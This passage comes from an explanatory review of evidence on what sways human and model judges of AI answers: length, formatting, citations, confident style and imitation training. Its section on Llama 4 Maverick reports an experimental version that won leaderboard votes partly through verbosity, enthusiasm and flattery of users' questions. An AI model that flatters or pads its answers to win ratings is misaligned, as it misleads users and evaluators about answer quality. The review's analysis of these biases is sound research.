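| Relevance | −0.31 | Language model |

If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-point lead gives an answer a 64 percent chance of winning for coherence, 60 percent for completeness and 51 percent for factuality. Factuality's weight is about a tenth of coherence's, but this may partly reflect noise in the factuality scores rather than how much people value truth. Random error in a score pulls its weight towards zero, and in the simplest case the weight shrinks in proportion to the share of the variation that is real. If factuality's true weight were 0.4, about seven-eighths of the variation in its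 scores would have to be noise to bring the weight down to 0.05. That is a lot, but automatic fact-checking of forum replies in 129 subject areas could be very noisy. The researchers ran VeriScore with a smaller model than usual and report that its results were consistent with the larger model's, but this doesn't show that either model was accurate.

The scale used for factuality is also uncertain. The researchers say they rescaled continuous scores to run from 1 to 5, but their list of criteria gives factuality a range of 0 to 1. If factuality kept the 0 to 1 range, the weight of 0.05 is the entire difference between a completely false answer and a completely true one. On the 1 to 5 range, that difference would be worth about 0.21, still far below the 1.63 for completeness.

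Some of the apparent preference for coherence may also be a preference for other qualities. A language model scored coherence, and Wu and Aji had found that GPT-4 gave lower language scores to answers whose only deliberate faults were factual. If something similar happened here, the coherence score partly measured the quality of the whole answer, including its accuracy.

The negative weight for relevance is another reason not to read the table as a list of what people value. Taken literally, it means that people prefer less relevant answers. The researchers suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance but lost anyway. The negative weight could also come from overlap between the criteria. A complete and coherent answer will nearly always be relevant, so the weight for relevance may be offsetting the weights of the other two. The full model, with all nine criteria, predicted 68 percent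 of choices, about as many as GPT-4o did when asked directly, and left almost a third unexplained.

Length is not among the nine criteria. Conciseness is, but the software measured it as lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry meaning on their own, such as nouns and verbs, so a long answer can score well on it. Its positive weight suggests that people dislike filler, not that they prefer short answers.

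### Changing only the layout or the length

Experiments avoid these problems if they keep the content fixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) presented the same content both as plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two people compared 30 of these pairs and chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, which could easily be chance with only 60 judgments. Four of the five language models tested chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53 percent of the time. The experiment suggests that people favor formatting less than most of these models do, but it is too small to show whether people favor it at all.

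Soumik also built pairs to test length. In 50 of them, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge was meant to call a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a full answer cut off partway. A judge who likes length for its own sake should choose the longer answer in both sets, while one who wants completeness should choose it only in the second. All five models preferred the full answer to the cut one at least 88 percent of the time. On the expanded pairs, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models leaned towards the longer version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter. Soumik did not show these pairs to people, so the best-designed test of length described here has results only for models.

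The closest evidence about people comes from an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The longer explanations may also have contained more reasons, but those reasons did not improve readers' judgment. This is fairly strong evidence that length can sway belief. However, the experiment measured trust in a single answer to a multiple-choice question, and a person choosing between two essays might behave differently.

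People do not respond to every surface feature. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added markers, such as appeals to authority or popular opinion, to otherwise identical answers. A model judge lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the marker. Human ratings of accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality stayed within 0.3 points of those for the originals. The researchers used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen limit, so this is better evidence than failing to find a difference. A similar test with padded answers would help show whether raters reward length for its own sake.

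*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length also hides errors. The researchers showed 24 professionals 15 logic questions, each with a GPT-5 explanation of 42 to 150 words, and asked whether the response was correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning before it intact. According to their statistical model, people caught the error 25 percent of the time in short responses, 54 percent in medium ones and 31 percent in long ones.

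A medium length may give readers enough reasoning to notice that the conclusion does not follow, without so much that they lose track. But each question had only one response, so the length bands also contained different questions. With only seven faulty responses across the three bands, one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The uncertainty ranges also overlap (13 to 42 percent for short responses, 36 to 71 for medium and 17 to 49 for long).

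None of these experiments varied coherence, so the evidence that people value it for its own sake is weaker than the evidence for length. An experimenter could test this by changing only the order of the claims in an answer. Ordinary votes can't isolate the effect of coherence, because well-organised answers tend to have other merits too. *SciArena* examined 200 votes involving OpenAI's o3, the system at the top of its leaderboard, and found that o3's answers had a clearer structure but also covered more ground, used more precise terms and gave more detail about the papers they cited. In one case, o3 explained how researchers had measured the number of meanings of the words that children use, while the other model only reported the finding. That explanation was a good reason to vote for o3's answer, regardless of its structure.

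### When do people prefer a shorter answer?

People care less about length when they want a particular fact. On Search Arena, the length coefficient for factual lookups was less than half the overall figure but still positive, so voters leaned slightly towards the longer answer. The systems already wrote less for these questions, averaging 168 words, compared with 393 for questions that asked for analysis. The crowd workers who rated WebGPT also liked direct answers, even when they were somewhat less complete.

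A longer answer also loses its advantage when the extra text is bad. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and automatic ratings of multilingual text, found that people slightly preferred longer responses. This preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. The researchers suspect that the longest responses contained gibberish, because the models were weak in some of the languages. If so, the raters were reading closely enough to notice it.

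Automatic judges can make people's taste for length look stronger than it is. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, GPT-4o disagreed with the human preference on 419 test pairs, and in 248 of them people had preferred the shorter answer. Because these are only the disagreements, they do not show that people preferred short answers in general, but GPT-4o evidently favoured length more than people did. A developer who used it in place of human raters would get a leaderboard that favours long answers more than human raters would.

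For research questions, the value of extra length depends on how well the reader can define the question. The *SciArena* team asked four researchers to spend an hour with each of several tools, including deep research systems. On well-defined questions, the researchers found SciArena's shorter answers about as good as the deep research systems' long reports and quicker to get. When exploring a subject, they sometimes found more useful material in the long reports.

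## Do people check the sources an answer cites?

The number of citations is a surface feature, but readers can also follow a citation to check whether the source supports the claim. People may therefore prefer cited answers because the citations look reassuring or because they checked the sources. Ordinary readers usually get only a link, whereas the raters of WebGPT and GopherCite saw the relevant passages.

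### Citation recall and precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. They counted each sentence as one statement and required a source for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

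Suppose the fluent Moon answer had five (invented) citations. Its first sentence, on the Moon's rotation, cites a page that supports it and a page on ocean tides that doesn't mention the rotation. The second sentence, on the bulge and the slowing spin, cites one page that describes the bulge and another that describes the slowing. The third claims that observers can see exactly half of the surface, but the page it cites gives the figure as 59 percent.

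The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 2/3, or 67 percent. For precision, the two pages on the bulge and the slowing both count, although each supports only part of its sentence:

citation precision = (full supports + useful partial supports) / all citations = (1 + 2) / 5 = 60%

A citation that supports part of a sentence counts as useful only if the sentence's citations together support the whole sentence and no single citation does. Without this rule, a system would lose points for combining sources.

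A system can raise one measure while lowering the other. If it cites dozens of pages for every sentence, recall will probably be high and precision low. If it adds a citation to only one easily supported sentence, precision will be perfect but recall poor. Neither measures whether the answer is true. If the third sentence had cited a careless blog post with the same "exactly half" claim, recall would rise to 100 percent and precision to 80 percent, but the sentence would still be false.

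### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used these measures to test four early products that searched the web and wrote answers with citations. In February and March 2023, they collected responses to 1,450 questions, including old Google searches, ELI5 posts and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The raters were 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test and received individual feedback on their mistakes. They rated each response's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 5, then checked its citations.

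| System | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

About half of the sentences lacked full support from their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they were attached to. One response included the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, with a citation to a NASA page. According to that page, researchers had used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a different achievement. A reader who asks about the telescope's discoveries is unlikely to know the difference, and the NASA address makes the claim look reliable.

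Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness rating of the four systems, and the reverse was true of YouChat. The correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the responses that seem more helpful are often those with inaccurate citations. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation can be reproduced from the averages in the table and so rests on four data points, one per system. It can't show whether a rater would prefer the worse-cited of two responses from the same system.

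The raters also had a good reason to mark Bing Chat down. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. These statements didn't answer the question, but copying helps precision because copied text nearly always matches its source. Bing Chat scored 44 on a 100-point measure of wording shared with its sources, while the other three systems scored 22 to 30. Copying explains Bing Chat's position in the table better than it explains the other systems' positions, because perplexity.ai copied the least and still had the second-highest precision.

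The workers rated usefulness before they checked the citations, so their ratings show how an answer looks to someone who has not opened its sources. The ratings don't show that people ignore bad citations once they find them.

These percentages describe products from more than three years ago. If about a quarter of those products' citations did not support their sentences, and failures were independent, a reader who opened two citations had about a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.745²) of finding at least one failure.

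### What a citation does to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether readers look at the sources an answer cites. They asked 303 people on Prolific to type in ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered, and the researchers cut each answer to three sentences. They randomly assigned people to see no citations, one or five. The study's website found the sources by searching Google for pages related to the finished answer, so the sources had no influence on what the answer said. For some people, the site replaced these sources with random ones from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and readers saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it.

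On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. GPT-4 wrote the answers in the same way for every group, so the higher trust is unlikely to come from better answers. This is fairly good evidence that citations raise readers' trust, although only by about 0.4 points. The effect is also less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest, because each person gave about ten ratings and the analysis treats them all as independent.

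The regression gives little support to the abstract's claim that trust increased even when the citations were random. Compared with no citations, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations scored 0.27 points below relevant ones, so they raised trust by only about 0.13. With roughly a thousand ratings on each side, a difference that small could easily be chance.

But the 0.27-point loss is also hard to attribute to the random sources. People who didn't move the mouse over a citation saw the same number whether the source was relevant or not, so a random citation couldn't affect their trust differently from a relevant one. People moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. A drop of that size in so few answers is too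 small to produce the whole gap. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups, or between the questions they asked.

Readers checked 9.8 percent of the answers that had citations, if seeing a source's address counts as checking. They opened a source with the mouse for at most that share of answers. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. Among those shown five citations, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those shown one. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a cursor is more likely to pass over five numbers in a row than over one.

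People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may not have caused the drop, although the abstract implies it did by describing a decrease in trust when people checked. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, and they theorize that people check when they already have doubts. One result fits that theory better. People who saw an irrelevant address did not give lower ratings to the next few answers, which they should have done if seeing it had damaged their trust in the system.

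### Votes from the public and from researchers

The best evidence on preferences between two answers, as opposed to trust in a single one, comes from public voting sites. Miroyan and colleagues examined votes on Search Arena, where visitors compare systems that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims, read the cited pages, and label each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it, or contradicting it. *SciArena* reports a similar analysis of 3,000 votes on answers drawn from the scientific literature, but combines irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. Both analyses added the number of citations in each category to the Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS had done with length.

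| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (with irrelevant) |

On Search Arena, a one-unit lead in supporting citations gives an answer a 57 percent chance of winning against an equally strong system. A one-unit lead in irrelevant citations gives it almost exactly the same chance. On SciArena, the chances are 54 percent for supporting citations and 46 percent for irrelevant ones. As with length, the units may differ between the two sites, so the sizes of the effects are hard to compare. But different units can't explain why irrelevant citations raise an answer's chances on Search Arena and lower them on SciArena, because changing the units can't turn a positive coefficient into a negative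 one.

The most obvious explanation is that the voters differ. Search Arena is open to anyone, and its 11,650 users asked for recommendations, analysis and guidance as well as facts. Most of what is known about SciArena's voters concerns the 102 researchers in its first phase, who had all published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. A researcher who knows a cited paper can object to its being cited for a claim it doesn't contain without opening it, while a visitor who sees an unfamiliar web address has to open the page to check whether it supports the answer.

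Access to the sources may also have helped the researchers. SciArena's voters could consult the papers, but we can't tell from their votes whether they did. The same uncertainty applies to Search Arena, so we can't assume that its voters looked at the sources and didn't care.

How the citations were labeled also explains part of the conflict. Miroyan and colleagues inspected the citations labeled irrelevant and found that some were only loosely related to the claim, while in others the claim differed slightly from the source. A voter could open such a page, find it helpful, and either miss the mismatch or decide that it didn't matter. The coefficient of 0.27 therefore does not mean that voters welcomed sources on a completely different subject. SciArena puts contradictions and irrelevant citations in the same category, so contradictions may account for some of its negative coefficient.

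Neither analysis can separate the effect of citations from the effect of the claims they accompany. An answer that makes ten more claims than its rival may also have six more supporting citations and four more irrelevant ones. If voters want more information, the coefficients for both kinds of citation will be positive even if nobody looks at the sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that users "may be influenced by the mere presence of citations". Ding and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, but the votes alone do not establish it.

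Voters did respond to the kind of source cited, or to something associated with it. After controlling for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that answers citing technical sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, while answers citing Wikipedia did slightly worse. They suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events. In one example about sports news, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winning answer cited the sports section of a news outlet, which had more recent information. A voter could reasonably prefer the winning answer with or without noticing its citation.

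Miroyan and colleagues also compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary chat arena, hiding the citations so they wouldn't influence the votes. The search version won 143 times, lost 156 times and tied 245 times. On Search Arena, the version without search faced search systems from Google and other companies, and the search systems won 126 to 90, with 99 ties. Visible citations may have contributed to that margin, but the comparison is rough because the questions and opponents also differed. In the chat arena, voters still preferred the search version for factual lookups, so better information can win votes even when its sources are hidden.

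### More sources, fewer citations

A later analysis seems to contradict the results from both sites. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 SciArena comparisons and found that researchers preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. The analysis left out ties and any pair in which one answer had no citations.

They measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is

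−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to the same paper score 0, and one citation to each of four papers scores 2. If the answer cites each of those four papers twice, it has eight citations but still scores 2.

Their regression also includes length and an estimate of how much content one answer has that the other lacks. It adjusts for the strength of each model, the subject and the type of question. The researchers repeated the analysis on 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions, where 31 people who had PhDs or were working towards them had judged the answers. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when it leads by one standard deviation on a given measure.

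| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Older sources | +0.7 (not significant) | – |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) |

The negative figure for citations comes from comparing answers whose citations are spread over their sources to the same degree, because the regression holds variety constant. An answer that cites four papers once each should do better than one that cites the same four papers twice each. An answer would not necessarily gain votes by dropping two of its papers, because that would also reduce variety. Repeated citations may clutter the text, or they may indicate that an answer relies on the same few studies.

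This largely explains the small positive coefficient for citations in *SciArena*. That analysis did not separate the variety of sources from the number of citations, and an extra citation often adds a new source. The benefit of the new source and the penalty for another citation would then partly cancel out. The results also don't conflict with the experiment by Ding and colleagues, which compared cited answers with uncited ones. Readers could want some sources and still dislike too many references. In that experiment, one citation raised trust about as much as five.

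Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the citations supported the claims, so their analysis doesn't test the finding that researchers favour correctly attributed citations. It also doesn't show that voters read the sources, because a judge can see that an answer cites many different papers without knowing what any of them says. Four language models judged the same SciArena pairs without access to the sources, and they favoured varied citations even more strongly than the researchers did.

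The length results show how much the controls matter. SciArena's small preference for longer answers disappeared when Hou and colleagues accounted for content and differences between models, which fits the idea that its voters wanted the extra information rather than length itself. On ResearchQA, however, length had by far the largest effect. All of those comparisons were between GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression didn't control for which model wrote the answer. If one model usually wrote longer answers that people liked for other reasons, the regression would attribute that preference to length. Hou and colleagues also point to differences in the raters and in how the two projects collected their judgments.

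The clearest sign that people inspected the citations is that human raters on ResearchQA marked down answers whose citations did not match their reference lists. In these answers, a citation number had no entry in the list, or the list had an entry that the text never cited. None of the four language models marked them down to a significant degree. Raters could find these mismatches by carefully comparing the text with the list, without opening any sources. The same check would not catch a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim.

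### Does a low rate of checking mean misplaced trust?

Readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did not check the sources for about nine in ten cited answers. Whether they trusted the answers too much depends on how accurate the answers were, which the researchers did not measure. Skipping the sources would have done little harm if nearly all of GPT-4's three-sentence answers were right, but would have been careless if many were wrong.

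The participants also had little reason to check. They chose the questions themselves, may already have known some of the answers, and earned two dollars whatever they did. People behave differently when they are supposed to find the right answer. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web more often than the participants here checked sources, particularly for the hedged answers. Self-reported searches are not directly comparable with mouse movements, but they suggest that how often people check depends on the task and on any warning they get.

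Checking also takes time. Liu and colleagues' trained workers needed about four minutes to rate one response and check its citations. That is probably too long for someone who wants to know why stale bread hardens, but it is obviously worthwhile for someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. A sensible reader would save the effort for surprising or important claims, and an average over all questions can't show whether people do this. Ding and colleagues did not find that people checked sources more often for political, factual or complex questions, but they did not record how much the answers mattered to the people who asked.

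A reader can also get some idea of how reliable a source is from the name of the journal or government agency, without following the citation. But the name does not show whether the source supports the claim. The NASA page cited for the exoplanet image, for example, was reliable but did not support the claim.

High rates of checking would not prove that trust was well placed either, because a person can open a long page, see that it is about the right subject and close it again. An experimenter could test whether citations mislead readers by attaching a supporting source to a claim for some people and a contradicting source to the same claim for others, then recording who opened the source and who changed their mind. If trust was equally high in both groups except among people who opened the contradicting source, the rest of that group would have been trusting a citation that did not support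 the claim.

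## Why did crowd ratings overestimate imitation chat models?

Experiments on tone, length or citations usually change one surface feature at a time. In early 2023, developers of open language models copied a whole style at once by training weaker models to write like ChatGPT, a method researchers call imitation. A developer collects a stronger model's answers to many requests and fine-tunes a weaker model on them, which means training it further so that it is more likely to write similar answers. The developer doesn't need to know how the stronger model works.

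Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 52,000 examples that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 written by people. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and the fine-tuning cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The researchers also warned that Alpaca often made things up. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which was true only until 1974.

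LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) made the better-known claim that a fine-tuned LLaMA 13B had reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Its training data consisted of about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. No people rated the answers. GPT-4 marked them out of 10 on 80 questions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the percentage is the ratio of the two totals:

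638 / 693 = 92%

The ratio of two models' marks doesn't measure their relative ability. In the same test, LLaMA 13B without fine-tuning earned 513 marks to Vicuna's 694, or 74 percent, although such models often fail to follow instructions. Its average of 6.4 out of 10 left little room on the scale to separate good answers from mediocre ones. GPT-4 also preferred ChatGPT's answer to Vicuna's on 55 percent of the questions. LMSYS described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific", but people who repeat the percentage can easily leave out that warning.

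### 71 raters and 255 prompts

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested these claims by building their own imitation models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion). Their main training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They varied the training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

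For the human evaluation, the researchers hired 71 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk at about $15 an hour. Each worker saw a request with one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each of 255 prompts, and the majority vote decided the result. The researchers had removed coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers.

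Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure counts every tie in the imitation model's favour. If raters called 40 percent of pairs equal, two identical models would each score 70 percent (0.40 plus half of 0.60). The result is therefore better evidence that raters found the two models about equal than that they preferred the imitation model.

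The imitation models did much worse on automatic tests than the crowd ratings suggested. Gudibande and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers). Fine-tuning on the broad mix of conversations did not improve the original model's score on any of the three. More imitation data left the scores flat or lowered them. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

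| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The style of the models' answers moved steadily towards ChatGPT's. The next table compares their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

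| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that crowd workers without expertise or much time could miss the difference. The raters did respond to more than style, however. Their ratings stopped rising as the amount of imitation data grew, but using larger base models raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

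### Two answers about actor-critic methods

The published example of a stylish but false answer is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on an older method called REINFORCE. REINFORCE tries a series of actions, adds up the rewards, and makes those actions more or less likely in future. The total depends heavily on luck, so learning is erratic. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The actor, which chooses actions, can then learn from whether an action turned out better than expected.

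According to ChatGPT's answer, the critic's estimates make learning more stable. The answer also mistakenly lists "function approximation" as an improvement, although REINFORCE can use that too. The imitation model's answer has the same layout, with an introduction, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that begins with "Overall", but all four differences in the list are wrong. For example, it describes REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic, and actor-critic methods as learning "the policy and actor" at the same time, when the actor is the policy. Gudibande and colleagues call the whole answer inaccurate, which is slightly harsh because its first sentence is roughly right.

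Someone who had used REINFORCE would reject the answer at the first item in the list, but anyone else would see two tidy answers with similar vocabulary. Gudibande and colleagues don't report how raters judged this pair, or whether it was among the 255 prompts, so it only illustrates how raters might miss an error.

GPT-4's judgments followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. GPT-4 presumably knew more about reinforcement learning than most people on Mechanical Turk, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the high ratings well. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that language models share some human biases. Alternatively, many of the imitation models' answers to these prompts may really have been good.

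### Did the raters get it wrong?

The ratings and the benchmarks measured different things. When the researchers categorised 50 random requests from ShareGPT, 31 percent asked the model to write something and only 16 percent were general questions. The rest included coding, brainstorming, chat and requests in other languages. Excluding coding, non-English and invalid requests, general questions would make up about a quarter. If the rated prompts had a similar mix, most gave a model few chances to make factual errors. Imitation had also taught the models to stay on task, which they had often failed to do before, so a worker who liked an imitation model's draft email may have been right.

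The benchmarks may also exaggerate how much the models got worse. An answer on Natural Questions counts as correct only if it matches a stored answer exactly, so a model that has learned to chat could lose marks for its wording even if it knows just as much. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between conversational training and the tests. The 6,000 factual examples may have helped partly by teaching the models to reply in a few words. But wording can't easily explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT is also conversational and scored twice as high as the broadly trained 13B model.

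The researchers did not check the answers to the 255 prompts for errors, so the claim that style deceived the raters is an inference. It is plausible because crowd workers rarely caught false claims in assertive text or in Wu and Aji's altered answers. A better-supported conclusion is that near-parity on everyday requests is weak evidence of how much a model knows. The ratings overestimated the imitation models when people treated the scores as a measure of general ability.

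A similar gap between votes and test scores appeared with a much stronger model, Llama-3-70b. According to *VibeCheck* (2024), it received about as many favourable votes on Chatbot Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although those models did better on tests such as MMLU. Its responses had more formatting and humour and fewer comments on ethics, all of which voters tended to favour. Differences in style predicted votes better for writing requests than for questions about science, technology and mathematics. This may be because style matters less when a question has a definite answer, or because the study's measures of style suited writing better.

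### Imitation after 2023

The 2023 study does not show that training on a stronger model's outputs fails in general. On short factual questions, narrow imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues tested only direct fine-tuning on finished answers, and they acknowledged that using the stronger model to give feedback might work better. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported large gains in mathematics and coding from fine-tuning smaller open models on worked solutions from its R1 model. These solutions included the reasoning behind each answer, which ordinary chat transcripts mostly leave out.

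Large developers also train smaller models from their own larger ones, a method known as distillation. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes how Meta used it to pass on abilities from a very large model, Behemoth, to a smaller one, Llama 4 Maverick. A company that owns both models can train the smaller one on the probabilities that the larger one gives to each possible next word, which carry more information than the finished text. Maverick's reputation suffered for a reason other than its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which were respectable for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the organisation was tracking when Maverick was released.

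### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, another name for Chatbot Arena. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributes the rating to "an experimental chat version", which Meta had submitted as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". This was not the model that people could download. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models. LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and changed its rules.

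The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second on the ordinary leaderboard and fifth with style control, which adjusts for length and layout. When LMArena tested the public version a few days later, it ranked 32nd. The models' scores were often close, so the drop in rank overstates the difference. Voters don't see a model's name until they have voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so Meta's reputation should not have affected the result.

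Private testing may have raised the score further. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 versions on the site in the month before the release, and that the site let some developers publish only their best result. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent random errors of the same size, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. Nobody outside Meta can tell from the number of versions alone how much selection helped Maverick.

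LMArena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, including the prompts, responses and votes. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the public version and had a language model compare the two sets of responses. Their score for each trait is, in effect, the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of it minus the share in which the public version did. The score for verbosity was 0.97, which means the experimental version was wordier in at least 97 percent of pairs. The scores were 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question.

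This is strong evidence that the two versions differed in style, but weaker evidence that style alone explains the gap between second place and 32nd. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places. Standard style control doesn't measure enthusiasm or flattery, and the experimental version fell again when Arena's *Sentiment Control* added tone and emoji. In that analysis, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Neither method can rule out that the experimental version also gave better answers.

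These studies also don't show that voters often chose wrong answers over right ones. One commenter on the newsletter thezvi called some of Maverick's winning answers "absurdly obnoxious and bad", but a few examples can't show how common such votes were. Findeis and colleagues found that the experimental version followed requested formats less strictly (−0.14), but they did not test whether it won the votes in which it had this fault. Factual correctness was not among the ten traits in which it fell furthest behind the public version. This suggests that their language model did not rate it as less accurate overall, although a model that doesn't look up facts could be biased by a confident style, just as a person could.

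In a separate sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, Findeis and colleagues found that voters tended to prefer answers with more structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Pairs in which the judge saw no difference in a trait pull its score towards zero, and two answers can differ in layout much more often than in accuracy, so the lower score for correctness does not mean that voters cared less about it.

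Crowd ratings may also have underestimated the public version. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* notes that it ranked below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, but an index of standard tests reported by The Decoder put it ahead of both that model and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maverick did badly on another test, made up of questions about long stories, so benchmarks don't clearly show which model was better either. To find out whether style misled the voters, researchers could check the claims in the published comparisons and count how often the less accurate answer won.

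## Why do fluency and confidence sway judgment?

Psychologists studied how easy reading, confident speech and long messages sway judgment decades before people began rating chatbot answers. They mostly used single sentences, human advisers or short persuasive texts, so much of their work applies to long answers only by inference. But they usually varied one cue at a time, which few studies of model answers have done, and the mechanisms they propose require different remedies.

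### Easy reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that the information is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing only the colour of the type. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in blue or red type, which was easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which was harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true more often.

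The colour of the type has nothing to do with where Osorno is, so ease of reading must have swayed the students. But the effect was small. The averages for easy-to-read and hard-to-read statements differed by only 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13). If judgments follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen easy-to-read statement would seem truer than a randomly chosen hard-to-read one about 54 percent of the time.

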